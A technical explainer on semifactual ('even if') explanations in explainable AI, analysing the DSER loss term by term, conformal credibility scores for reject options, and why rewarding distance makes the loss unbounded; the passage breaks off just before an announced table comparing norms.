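# Generating "even if" explanations by optimisation over feasibility, sparsity and distance

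## What is an "even if" explanation, and why search for one by minimising a loss?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that gives reasons for the decisions of automated systems. One common way to do this is to describe a slightly different case and report what the system would have decided. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have altered the decision: if you had asked for a shorter term, the bank would have approved the loan. A *semifactual* describes a change that would not have altered it: even if you had doubled your income, the bank would still have refused. Both examples come from *"Even if" Explanations*, a survey of the subject by Aryal and Keane (2023).

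A search for a counterfactual looks for a small change, and a search for a semifactual looks for a large one. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) illustrates this with a refused loan of $70,000. The counterfactual reply is that a request for $68,000 would have succeeded, a change of only $2,000. The semifactual reply is that even a request for $10,000 would have failed, a change of $60,000. The same applicant could hardly receive both replies, since a bank that approves $68,000 would normally approve $10,000 too. The counterfactual gives the applicant something to do, while the semifactual suggests that the main obstacle was something other than the size of the loan, perhaps a poor credit score.

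Such an explanation can seem unhelpful, and Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, concede that a semifactual has an "evil" use: it can persuade people that nothing they do will matter, so they may as well accept the decision. It can also be read more kindly, as telling them where not to waste effort. Semifactuals can also be good news. In another of Aryal and Keane's examples, a customer with a credit score of 550 has a $20,000 loan approved and learns that a request for $65,000 would have succeeded too, though one for $70,000 would not.

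### Inputs, features and the boundary

The case being explained is the *input* x, a list of numbers that each give the value of one *feature*, such as loan amount, income or credit score. A *classifier* is a function h that assigns each input one of a fixed set of decisions, here "approve" or "refuse". If each input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the classifier divides that space into regions, and the *decision boundary* is where the decision changes. A counterfactual is a changed input x' on the other side of the boundary from x, while a semifactual is a changed input x' on the same side. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a semifactual as moving toward the boundary and stopping just before crossing it. A semifactual and a counterfactual can therefore be close together. For the customer with the 550 score, $65,000 gives a semifactual and $70,000, a little further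 along the same line, gives a counterfactual.

To measure how "far" or "near" a change is, one must be able to compare a change in dollars with a change in years. The usual remedy is to *standardise* each feature, by subtracting its mean over the data set and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a change of 1 means one standard deviation whatever the feature measures. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what would give a student an average predicted score. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, the search on raw numbers gave a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that ends near 4, and hardly changed the exam score. After they rescaled the features, the answer was 2.9 and 34.1. A semifactual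 search on raw numbers has the opposite bias. It seeks long distances, so it favours changing the features with the largest numbers, such as those in dollars rather than years.

### Why far, and why along few features?

An "even if" explanation is stronger when it describes a larger change. An applicant who hears that doubling their income would not have helped may still wonder whether tripling it would. Hearing that tripling it would not have helped leaves less to wonder about, so Aryal and Keane's survey ranks that explanation higher.

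The direction of the change matters as well as its size. The change has to push toward the other decision without bringing it about. "Even if you had asked for $500,000, we would still have refused" changes one feature by a large amount but explains nothing, because people don't expect a bigger loan to be easier to get.

Explanations that change few features are easier to understand. A single changed feature is the ideal in the survey, but the survey's only stated reason is that fewer "is assumed to be better for psychological reasons". There is also a logical reason to change few features, which is that the effects of several changes can cancel out. An applicant with a higher income but a worse credit score may well still be refused, but the applicant learns nothing about income from that.

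### From stored cases to constructed points

Semifactuals entered AI as *a fortiori* arguments, which support a claim by showing that it holds in a harder case. They were first used in case-based reasoning, where a system decides a new case by looking up similar past cases and can then show one of them as its justification. In 2004, Donal Doyle and colleagues argued that a past case lying between the new case and the decision boundary is often more persuasive than the most similar one. For example, if a system judges a patient with a moderate temperature fit to go home, a past patient who was sent home with a much higher temperature is a stronger precedent than one with the same moderate temperature. Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, uses the term *a fortiori* for this arrangement.

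*KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) gives the example most people will recognise. A friend in a bar tells you that you are over the drink-driving limit. To convince you, she should point to someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little as you, had drunk *less*, and was still over the limit. The paper reports that in the 2004 experiment an expert preferred the more marginal case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. The idea lasted, although this evidence is weak because it comes from one expert and nine cases.

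Doyle's method was laborious because an expert had to draw a curve for each feature and each class to show how much a given difference would add to an explanation. Cummins and Bridge needed no curves. They used the nearest stored case with a *different* decision to locate the boundary, then showed the same-class case most similar to that stored case. When they put explanations from the two methods side by side, 27 of 30 people preferred theirs and two preferred Doyle's. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) describes another method, which fits a logistic regression to the neighbourhood of the new case. The explanation is the stored neighbour with the most marginal probability under that model.

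All these methods can only return cases that are already in the store. Cummins and Bridge used records of 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, and their method found no suitable case for 20% to 41% of queries, depending on the variant. Doyle's method failed for only 5%, but it required little of a case beyond the right class. Sparse explanations are even harder to find in a store, because two real people seldom differ in only one respect. In their survey, Aryal and Keane tested a method that looks for the stored case furthest from the query on one feature while matching it on as many others as possible. On three of seven data sets, none of the cases it chose differed from the query in only one or two features.

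The alternative to retrieving a stored case is to construct one. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, constructed cases but didn't show them to users. They altered the query one feature at a time, had the model label each artificial case, and used the labels to work out which features mattered locally. They then chose a stored case to show, because users are more likely to trust something that really happened. A method that constructs its explanation shows the artificial case itself, so it can change exactly one feature, by as much as the model allows. But there is no guarantee that such a case could exist. In the law-school data, where race takes only the values 0 and 1, Wachter and colleagues' unconstrained search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4.

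### The counterfactual loss, with one sign reversed

Explanations drawn from a store can be ranked as a finite list. If any point in space can be an explanation, there are infinitely many candidates, and choosing one requires a way to compare them. A *loss* gives each candidate a number, with lower being better, so the search for an explanation becomes a search for the lowest number. This search requires only the ability to query the classifier, without knowing how it works inside.

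Wachter and colleagues set the pattern for counterfactuals. Their own example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. In the form that Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give it, the task is to choose the x' that minimises

ℓ(h(x'), y') + λ · cost(x, x')

Here y' is the decision the applicant would like. The prediction loss ℓ is small when the model's output for x' matches y' and larger when it does not. The cost measures how much the applicant would have to change, and the positive number λ sets how heavily that cost counts. (In the 2017 original, λ multiplies the prediction error instead, and the search raises it step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target. A large λ therefore means "insist on the new decision" in one paper and "insist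 on a cheap change" in the other.)

Two edits turn this into a loss for semifactuals. The target becomes the decision the model has already made, h(x), and the sign in front of the cost changes from plus to minus:

ℓ(h(x'), h(x)) − λ · cost(x, x')

A semifactual loss rewards distance from the original input x, which a counterfactual loss penalises. A counterfactual search starts at x, which doesn't have the desired decision, and looks for the closest point outside the region that shares x's decision. In a semifactual search, x already has the desired decision, so the search moves as far from x as it can while staying in that region. The prediction loss now keeps the search from leaving. If the region is unbounded in some direction, the total loss may have no minimum, because it can keep falling as the distance grows.

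The two-term version does not discourage changing every feature, so it needs a further penalty on the number of features changed. Artelt and Hammer's loss, usually abbreviated DSER, for Diverse Semifactual Explanations of Reject, has terms for all of these requirements. It is one of several proposals. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney observe that semifactuals, unlike counterfactuals, have no universally accepted formalisation, and that any formalisation must balance two conflicting aims, making a large change and changing few features.

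### Four ways to measure a change

Both aims concern the size of the change, but each uses a different measure of it. For example, with three standardised features, the change x' − x = (3, −4, 0) raises the first by 3, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the third unchanged.

| Measure | What it computes | Value for (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes, 3 + 4 | 7 |
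| L2 | Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 |

These are *norms*, which measure the length of a vector. L0 is called a norm only by custom, because doubling a vector should double its norm, but doubling every change here leaves L0 at 2.

The change (5, 0, 0) also has an L2 length of 5, but its L0 is 1. If the decision stays the same, this change is the better explanation by the usual standards for semifactuals. Aryal and Keane's survey scores methods using L0 for sparsity and L2 for distance. For counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 as the distance measure, after dividing each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature normally varies. Minimising L1 tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas minimising the squared Euclidean distance tends to spread small changes over all of them.

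### Explaining why a model declined to decide

Artelt and Hammer did not have loans mainly in mind when they wrote their loss. They wanted to explain cases in which a model gives no decision. Most classifiers return an answer for any input, however unlike the training data it may be. A *reject option* lets the model abstain when it would probably be wrong. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970, according to Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*. (The word invites confusion with the loan example. A refused applicant has received a decision; a rejected input has not.)

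Artelt and Hammer give the example of a phishing filter. The filter removes an email when it is certain that the email is malicious, and delivers it when it is certain that the email is harmless. When it is uncertain, it should do neither, and the email can go to the user with a warning or to the security department for a closer look. This requires a function r(x) that scores how certain the model is about x, and a threshold θ. The model rejects x whenever r(x) < θ. A simple choice for r is the probability the model assigns to the most likely class. Raising θ reduces the errors among the model's answers, but the model answers fewer cases, and someone has to deal with the rest.

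The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the input falls where the model cannot tell the classes apart, such as an email that looks half like an invoice and half like a scam. In novelty rejection, the input resembles nothing in the training data, such as an email in a language the filter has never processed. A user who sees only "no decision" cannot tell which of these happened, or what about the email caused it. A semifactual gives a partial answer, such as "even if the email had contained no links, the filter would still have declined to classify it." The user then knows that the links were not the main reason the filter abstained.

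The geometry is the same as in the loan example. The rejected inputs form a region whose boundary lies where r(x) reaches θ, and the search looks for a distant point inside that region that differs from x in few features. For an ordinary classifier, the condition "still in the same class", h(x') = h(x), replaces "still rejected", r(x') < θ, and the rewards and penalties on the change stay the same. Aryal and Keane's 2026 comparison of eight methods included DSER and used five ordinary two-class data sets, on subjects such as credit, income and diabetes.

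## What does each term of the loss do?

Artelt and Hammer score each candidate x' by adding up five terms, each with its own positive weight C.

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | C_feas · max(r(x') − θ, 0) | a penalty once the model is certain enough to accept x' |
| Certainty floor | C_sf · max(r(x) − r(x'), 0) | a penalty if the model is less certain about x' than about x |
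| Sparsity | C_simple · max(‖x' − x‖₀ − μ, 0) | a penalty for each changed feature beyond the first μ |
| Distance | −C_sim · ‖x' − x‖₂ | a reward that grows as x' moves away from x |
| Diversity | C_div · (number of changed features that earlier explanations also changed) | a penalty for repetition |

The expression max(a, 0) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, so a penalty of this form is zero until x' passes some limit. Artelt and Hammer call the distance term "similarity", which is misleading because the term lowers the loss when x' is *unlike* x.

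### Where the certainty score comes from

The feasibility term and the certainty floor both depend on the certainty score r(x). The loss works with any such score. In their experiments, Artelt and Hammer used one from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that grade a new case by comparing it with labelled cases the model did not train on. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) gives the full calculation.

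In the phishing filter example, 99 labelled emails, called the *calibration set*, are held back for the comparison. The *non-conformity score* for an email and a proposed label is the highest probability the filter gives to any other label minus the probability it gives to the proposed one. The score ranges from −1, when the filter gives the proposed label a probability of 1, to +1, when it gives another label a probability of 1. Each calibration email gets one score, for its true label.

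A new email arrives, and the filter gives "malicious" a probability of 0.55 and "harmless" 0.45. The non-conformity score is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 for "malicious" and +0.10 for "harmless". Each label's *p-value* is the number of calibration emails that score at least as high, divided by 99 + 1. Suppose 20 calibration emails score −0.10 or more, and 12 score +0.10 or more. The p-values are then 0.20 for "malicious" and 0.12 for "harmless". The predictor picks "malicious" because it has the larger p-value. That p-value, usually called the *credibility*, becomes r(x). If θ is 0.4, the filter makes no decision, because only a fifth of the calibration emails fitted their true labels as poorly as this email fits its best label.

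The more common version of the formula, as in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), also adds 1 to the count in the numerator, which would make r(x) = 0.21. This hardly matters here because every p-value rises by the same 0.01, so raising θ by 0.01 gives the same decisions.

The credibility score lies between 0 and 1, and with 99 calibration emails it moves in steps of 0.01. It depends only on the gap in probability between the two most probable labels, because the best label's non-conformity score is that gap with a minus sign. According to *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors* (2018), low credibility can be a sign that a case is not representative of the training data. With this non-conformity score, though, high credibility does not show that a case is representative. If an email resembles nothing in the training data but the filter gives "malicious" a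 probability of 0.99, its credibility is high and the filter accepts it.

A low credibility threshold also accepts some cases that a different conformal rule would decline. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept a prediction only if exactly one label has a p-value above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, their rule declines the email in the example because both p-values, 0.20 and 0.12, exceed the threshold, so neither label is ruled out. The credibility rule accepts the email because it uses only the larger p-value.

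### A band of acceptable certainty

With r(x) = 0.2 and θ = 0.4, the loss does not penalise a candidate's certainty as long as r(x') lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Above 0.4, the model would make a decision, so x' would no longer be rejected. Below 0.2, the model still rejects x', but its certainty is lower than it was for x.

The certainty floor is meant to discourage trivial claims like the one about the $500,000 loan, where the change makes the other decision less likely. In that case, r could be the model's probability of approval and θ the cut-off for approving. Asking for a larger loan lowers r, so the floor penalises it. The equivalent claim for the filter is "even if the email had been harder to classify, the filter would still have declined".

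The certainty penalty is zero once x' is as certain as x, and nothing in the loss rewards a further rise. The formula is therefore weaker than the aim stated by Artelt and Hammer, who write that the certainty of x' should not be worse than that of x and "ideally it should be larger". Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, restate the loss and describe this part as making the semifactual more certain than the original, "to be convincing". Artelt and colleagues' 2026 paper on computational hardness gives a description that fits the formula better, in which the distance to the decision boundary stays the same or shrinks.

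Because r is allowed to stay the same, the loss permits a large class of explanations that change irrelevant features. Suppose the filter takes no account of the hour at which an email was sent. Changing the hour leaves r unchanged, so neither certainty penalty applies, however large the change. The distance term then favours such a feature over one that matters, since a large enough change to a feature that matters would move r out of the band. The resulting explanation may be "even if the email had arrived at midnight, the filter would still have declined". This is useful to someone who suspected the hour was the problem, but it is not an *a fortiori* argument, because the change doesn't make the case any harder. Artelt and Hammer accept this consequence and present the identification of irrelevant features as a benefit of the method.

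### Counting changes and measuring them

With μ = 1, the sparsity term adds no penalty when one feature changes, C_simple when two change, and twice that when three change. Changing fewer than μ features doesn't reduce the term further. A shift of 0.001 in a standardised feature counts as much as a shift of 10. When Aryal and Keane compare stored cases, they treat two values of a continuous feature as the same if they differ by less than 20% of a standard deviation, but the loss has no such tolerance. It counts a feature as unchanged only if the value is *exactly* the original one, which causes trouble for a solver that moves through continuous space.

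The distance term is linear, so the tenth standard deviation of change lowers the loss as much as the first. But someone who has heard that ten times their income would not have helped learns little from hearing the same about eleven times. Artelt and Hammer call the sparsity and distance terms "kind of contradictory", since changing another feature is one way to increase the distance.

### Several explanations for one case

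A rejected email may have many valid semifactuals, and a single one may not answer the user's question. Artelt and Hammer therefore produce k explanations, one after another, and keep a list F of the features already used.

1. Start with F empty, so that the diversity term is zero.
2. Minimise the loss to get one semifactual.
3. Add every feature that it changed to F.
4. Minimise again with the new F, and repeat until there are k semifactuals.

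If the first explanation changes the links, C_div penalises changing them again in the second search. The second explanation may therefore change the attachments instead, and the third may change the sender's address. Two explanations count as diverse here if they change different features. *The Utility of “Even if…” Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (Kenny and Huang, 2023) defines diversity differently. Its method, S-GEN, chooses all the explanations together and rewards the average distance between them, so two explanations can count as diverse even if both change the loan amount, provided that the amounts are far apart.

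Choosing explanations one at a time is simpler, but the order matters because later searches have fewer unused features to choose from. A case with 12 features and μ = 1 can give at most 12 one-feature explanations before a feature has to repeat. The paper's pseudocode calls the features in F "black-listed", but the loss only penalises their reuse. With C_div = 1 and C_sim = 1, a search will reuse a feature if doing so gains more than one standard deviation of distance over the best unused one, other things being equal.

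The printed formula also mistakenly omits the subscript that would tie the count to each feature in F, as does Aryal and Keane's restatement. Read literally, the term would penalise every changed input equally, whichever features it changed, and would not encourage diversity. The surrounding text makes clear that the intended meaning is the one in the table above.

### Three candidates compared

The following example applies the published formula to invented inputs. All weights are 1, θ is 0.4, μ is 1 and r(x) is 0.2. The diversity term is zero because this is the first explanation. Changes are measured in standard deviations.

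| Candidate | r(x') | Feasibility | Certainty floor | Sparsity | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one feature by 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| B: three features by 2 each | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | −3.46 | −1.36 |
| C: one feature by 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −9.5 |

A is what the method should return. It changes one feature by a fair amount and brings the case closer to acceptance, but the model still declines it. B is farther from the original case, at √12 ≈ 3.46, but its two extra features add 2 to the loss, and crossing the threshold adds a little more. C has by far the lowest loss, but it isn't a semifactual, because the model accepts it with high certainty. That acceptance adds only 0.5 to C's loss, while its distance subtracts 10.

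A larger weight on feasibility changes the order. C's loss is 0.5 · C_feas − 10, which is higher than A's −2 only when C_feas exceeds 16. Setting C_feas to 17 therefore puts C behind A. But a fourth candidate that also has a certainty of 0.9 and changes the same feature by 100 would have a loss of 8.5 − 100 = −91.5 at that weight. C_feas has to exceed 196 to put this candidate behind A, and 1,996 if the change is 1,000.

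The certainty floor is meant to prevent trivial claims, but it fails in the same way. Since r cannot fall below 0, making the case as unclear as possible adds at most 0.2 to the loss in this example. A candidate that changes one feature by 2.5 and brings r down to 0 produces such a trivial claim, yet its loss is 0.2 − 2.5 = −2.3, which is lower than A's.

### Why the loss has no minimum

No choice of weights avoids this. Each penalty has a ceiling:

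- feasibility can cost at most C_feas · (1 − θ), because r is at most 1;
- the certainty floor can cost at most C_sf · r(x), because r is at least 0;
- sparsity can cost at most C_simple · (d − μ), where d is the number of features;
- diversity can cost at most C_div times the number of features in F.

These upper bounds sum to a constant K, so the loss of any candidate at distance t from x is at most K − C_sim · t. Because t can grow without limit, the loss has no lower bound. Artelt and Hammer define the semifactual as the point in all of d-dimensional space where the loss is lowest, but no such point exists there for any positive weights.

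This problem occurs even when the rejected region is small and bounded. The penalty for leaving the region is limited, but the reward for distance grows without limit, so the loss still favours points far outside it. The counterfactual loss doesn't have this problem because it penalises distance from x, which keeps the search nearby.

The argument depends on r having an upper limit, as both credibility and class probability do. The general definition of a reject option allows any non-negative certainty score, including one that grows at least in proportion to distance in every direction. With such a score, a large enough C_feas could stop the loss from falling. But it would be an odd choice, because the model would become ever more certain the further a case lay from its data.

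In practice, a search may still return a sensible answer. Near the threshold, the feasibility penalty can rise faster than the distance reward. With C_feas = 20 and C_sim = 1, this happens wherever r rises by more than 0.05 per standard deviation. A solver that starts close to x and takes modest steps can settle in a local minimum there and never find the much lower values far away. Its answer then depends on where it starts and how it moves as well as on the loss, so the choice of solver matters more here than for a loss with a global minimum.

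### Bounds, caps and hard constraints

The simplest repair is to keep each feature within the range seen in the training data. This limits how far away a candidate can be, so the loss can no longer fall forever. Kenny and Huang do something similar with "actionable" ranges, which a person sets in advance. The version of their method that uses a causal model moves any value outside its range back to the edge at every step. They also explicitly assume in their analysis that the reward for distance is finite.

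However, bounds do not make the answer valid. Suppose the limit for C's feature allows a change of 5, and r is still 0.9 at that point. The loss is then 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, which is lower than A's, and the model still accepts the point.

Capping the distance reward has much the same effect. The loss could ignore any distance beyond some D, so that the reward never exceeds C_sim · D. In their survey, Aryal and Keane rank stored cases with a score that is also capped. It divides the difference on the key feature by the largest difference available, so it never exceeds 1. A cap also has the advantage of reflecting the idea that, beyond some point, a larger change is no more convincing.

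Once bounds or a cap limit the distance, a large enough C_feas *can* enforce feasibility. Suppose D = 10, C_sim = 1 and θ = 0.4, with the same 99 calibration emails as before. Certainty moves in steps of 0.01, so the smallest possible overshoot is 0.01. If C_feas is above 1,000, any candidate with r(x') of 0.41 or more has a penalty over 10, while the distance term lowers its loss by at most 10. Its loss is therefore above zero, which is worse than the unchanged input's loss of exactly zero. The exception is a candidate with r(x') of exactly 0.40, which has no penalty even though the model accepts it, because the model rejects only when certainty is *below* θ. Using a slightly lower θ in the loss than in the reject rule fixes this.

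A weight of 1,000 is in effect a hard constraint. One can also impose the constraint directly by discarding every candidate that the model accepts, which removes B and C and leaves A. Kenny and Huang's causal version comes close to this. It samples points near each new point, and if the new point or any of the samples would change the outcome, it returns the point from the previous step. Sampling nearby points also guards against semifactuals that are only barely valid.

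A hard constraint alone is not enough either. If the filter ignores the hour of sending, the rejected region has no end in that direction, so a larger change is always available. In the hardness paper, Artelt and colleagues describe a formulation that maximises the change subject only to the decision staying the same, and add that it is meaningful only if features are binary or categorical. With 20 yes-or-no features, a change can involve at most 20 of them, so there is a largest change. Continuous features require both the constraint, to keep the explanation valid, and a limit on distance, to keep the search bounded.

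### The missing plausibility term

No term in the loss checks whether x' could exist. Artelt and Hammer say in their conclusion that they ignored plausibility and cannot guarantee realistic explanations, and they suggest adding constraints for it. Suppose the rejected email has 2 links and the standard deviation for links is 3. A change of −2 standard deviations gives an email with −4 links, and the loss treats it the same as an email with 8 links.

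Rewarding distance makes the omission more serious than it would be for counterfactuals, which stay close to a real case, because there is less data further from x. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) reports a clear trade-off in its experiments with images, where semifactuals further from the original may lose some plausibility.

Kenny and Huang multiply the distance reward by a plausibility score instead of adding the two. They argue that only multiplication ensures that a high reward requires high plausibility. Their formula for cases without a causal model does not quite achieve this. The score is e raised to the power 1/(s² + γ), where s is the distance to the nearest training example and γ is a constant that prevents division by zero. As s grows, the score falls, but only towards 1, since e⁰ = 1. For very distant points, the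 product is therefore almost equal to the distance alone and still grows without limit. The ranges on the features stop the search from moving arbitrarily far. A score that fell to zero quickly enough, as a bell-shaped probability density does, would make the product work as intended.

An added penalty can work too, if it grows with distance. Aryal and Keane's 2024 tests measure plausibility as the Euclidean distance s from x' to the nearest training example. Suppose one adds C_plaus · s to the loss, and let R be the distance from x to the furthest training example. A candidate at distance t from x is at least t − R from every training example, so the penalty adds at least C_plaus · (t − R) to the loss, while the distance term subtracts C_sim · t. If C_plaus is larger than C_sim, the penalty eventually exceeds the distance term, and the loss rises again far from the data. The penalty would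 therefore keep explanations near real cases and stop the loss from falling without limit. The constraint on the decision would still be needed, because the model might accept the point with the lowest loss.

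## Why do sparsity and distance pull against each other?

Artelt and Hammer call the sparsity and distance terms "kind of contradictory" and advise finding a suitable balance for each scenario. How hard that is depends on how much distance each extra feature can add, which they don't work out.

The unchanged input has the best possible sparsity, since no feature differs, and the worst possible distance, zero. Moving away from it means changing at least one feature, but with μ = 1 the first change adds no penalty. If that feature could move without limit, it could supply all the distance and the two terms would never conflict. They conflict because a single feature can move only until it reaches the limit of the data's range or the decision boundary.

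### The square root of the number of changes

Suppose that each standardised feature can move by at most B, and that no combination of such changes alters the decision. Moving k features by B each gives a Euclidean distance of √(k · B²) = B√k. With μ = 1, the loss is then

C_simple · (k − 1) − C_sim · B√k

Each extra feature adds the same penalty as the one before but less distance. With B = 3, the second feature adds 1.24 to the distance, the third adds 0.95 and the fourth 0.80. The table gives the loss for B = 3 and C_simple = 1.

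| Features changed | Distance | Penalty | Loss if C_sim = 1 | Loss if C_sim = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | −3.00 | −6.00 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 1 | **−3.24** | −7.49 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 2 | −3.20 | −8.39 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 3 | −3.00 | −9.00 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 8 | −1.00 | **−10.00** |
| 16 | 12.00 | 15 | 3.00 | −9.00 |

To find the best number of changes for any weights, treat k as continuous and set the slope of the loss to zero. This gives C_simple = C_sim · B / (2√k), and therefore

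k = (C_sim · B / 2C_simple)²

The formula gives 2.25 and 9 for the two columns of the table. The best whole numbers are 2 and 9, if the input has that many features.

Because of the square, doubling either C_sim or B roughly quadruples the best number of changes. With both weights at 1, the formula gives one change for B = 2 and nine for B = 6. Weights that produce one-feature explanations on one data set can therefore produce nine-feature explanations on another whose features vary more widely. C_simple must exceed about 0.41 · C_sim · B to guarantee a single change, because a second feature adds (√2 − 1) · B to the distance.

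The conflict is weaker when one feature can move much further than the others. If one feature can move by 10 and another by 3, changing both gives a distance of √109 ≈ 10.44, so the second adds only 0.44. Standardising can create such features. A yes-or-no feature that is true for 1% of cases has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching it from "no" to "yes" counts as a change of about 10 standard deviations. Changing this feature alone then gives a low loss because the feature is rare, though it may be of no interest to the user.

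Raising μ doesn't relax the conflict so much as move it. In their 2026 comparison, Aryal and Keane ran DSER with every weight at 1 and μ = 2. A second change is then free, so the lowest loss uses at least two features whenever a second can add any distance without breaking the other conditions. Yet the same comparison treats one changed feature as the ideal and gives an explanation with two only half marks for sparsity. (What a solver returns can be quite different from the minimum: in Aryal and Keane's 2024 tests, DSER's explanations were usually the sparsest and always the closest to the input.)

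### When the decision boundary gets in the way

So far no change has affected the decision. Now suppose a bank's model has refused a loan. The model's score depends on income and credit score, but not on the hour the application arrived. Each feature can move by up to 3 standard deviations in either direction. Raising either income or credit score by one standard deviation adds 1 to the model's score, and the bank approves the loan if the model's score rises by more than 1.

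Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the changes in income, credit score and hour. In a semifactual, δ₁ + δ₂ must be at most 1, so that the bank still refuses. The certainty floor requires δ₁ + δ₂ to be at least 0, so that the case for approval gets no weaker. With both limits as hard constraints, C_sim = 1 and μ = 1, the furthest allowed change for each choice of features is as follows.

| Features changed | Change (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) | Change in score | Distance | Loss |
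|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Hour | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| Income and hour | (1, 0, 3) | 1 | 3.16 | C_simple − 3.16 |
| Income and credit score | (3, −3, 0) | 0 | 4.24 | C_simple − 4.24 |
| All three | (3, −3, 3) | 0 | 5.20 | 2 · C_simple − 5.20 |

Changing all three features gives the lowest loss when C_simple is below about 0.95. Changing only income and credit score is best from there to about 1.24, and changing only the hour is best above that.

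The explanation with two changes would be "even if your income had been 3 standard deviations higher and your credit score 3 lower, we would still have refused." This is true, but only because the fall in credit score cancels the rise in income. The higher income alone would have led to approval, since it raises the score by 3 when anything above 1 is enough. An applicant could easily conclude that income makes no difference, when a rise of a little over one standard deviation would have secured the loan. The distance term rewards this cancellation, because each change allows the other to be larger without changing the decision. It even favours complete cancellation over the change (3, −2, 0), which would bring the application right up to the boundary but has a smaller distance, 3.61.

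In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane list a requirement that rules out such explanations, which is that the unchanged outcome should not depend on "subtle interactions with other variables". The loss has no term for this, but one can check for it afterwards by running the model with each change applied on its own. With three or more changes, it is safer to test every smaller combination too, since two changes may together cancel a third. For three changes, that means six extra queries.

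A high C_simple prevents cancellation but selects a change to the hour of application. No value of C_simple selects (1, 0, 0), the one-feature change from which the applicant would learn something about income, because it has the same sparsity penalty as changing the hour (zero) but only a third of the distance. The distance term favours weakly relevant features as well as irrelevant ones. If a feature adds w to the score per standard deviation, it can increase by 1/w standard deviations before the decision changes, up to a limit of 3, so a feature with half the influence can move twice as far within that limit.

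Requiring the score to rise by at least 0.5 would exclude irrelevant features, but it would also make the conflict more than twice as strong, because no irrelevant feature could then supply distance. The best single change would be (1, 0, 0), at distance 1, while the pair (3, −2.5, 0) would reach a distance of 3.91. C_simple would therefore have to exceed about 2.91 for the single change to be the better choice.

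### Irrelevant features and key features

In 2022, *Alterfactual Explanations* proposed a separate type of explanation that changes irrelevant features on purpose, arguing that they should change as much as possible because a small change would not make their irrelevance clear. An example is "No matter what your gender is, the decision would not change." The strictly sparse solution in the loan example, which moves the hour as far as it will go, is also of this type.

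In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) define an alterfactual as the point farthest from the input that keeps both the decision and the distance to the decision boundary the same. In the loan example, that point is (3, −3, 3), which changes both relevant features. They acknowledge that an unchanged distance to the boundary does not guarantee unchanged relevant features, but report that it was a good indicator in their experiments on images of ankle boots and sneakers. Their alterfactual images kept the model's decision 96.2% of the time and had an average similarity to the originals of 0.32, where 1 means identical. Counterfactual images from the same system had an average similarity of 0.90.

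The same paper describes semifactuals as keeping the overall change minimal, as counterfactuals do. On that view, sparsity and distance would not conflict, but the best semifactual would be the unchanged input unless something else moved it toward the boundary. The view also fits poorly with one of the works cited for it, *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, which scored semifactual images by their distance from the original and counted a larger distance as better.

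Another way to deal with the conflict is to reward distance on only one feature. Aryal and Keane's 2026 method picks a key feature, then rewards a large change in that feature and a small total change in all the others. In the loan example with income as the key feature, each unit of income above 1 still requires a one-unit fall in credit score, but that fall now counts against the explanation. The method treats the two changes as separate goals, so it doesn't forbid this exchange, but it rewards only the rise in income.

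The method also tests whether the key feature's contribution to keeping the decision falls as the feature moves away from its original value. A larger loan request passes because each extra $1,000 makes approval less secure. An irrelevant feature, such as the hour of application, should fail because it contributes nothing at any value. Aryal and Keane then look for a "hidden feature" whose contribution rises at the same time, such as a credit score good enough to support the larger loan. Ideally, the hidden feature's own value doesn't change. In the cancelling pair, by contrast, the bank still refuses because the explanation has lowered the applicant's credit score.

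### How the norm changes the conflict

The √k in the derivation comes from measuring distance by Euclidean length (L2). Under L1, which sums the absolute changes, moving k features by B each gives a distance of kB, so each extra feature adds the full B instead of a diminishing amount. The loss is therefore lowest at one of two extremes. Every feature changes if C_sim · B is greater than C_simple, and only one changes if it is smaller.

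L-infinity distance measures only the largest single change, so it is B however many features change. Changing a second feature therefore adds a penalty but no distance. If all features have the same range, sparsity and distance no longer conflict, and any positive C_simple is enough to give a one-feature explanation.

The following table applies all three norms to the loan example. The last two columns give the value of C_simple above which a single change has the lowest loss. For the final column, the hour is removed from the features.

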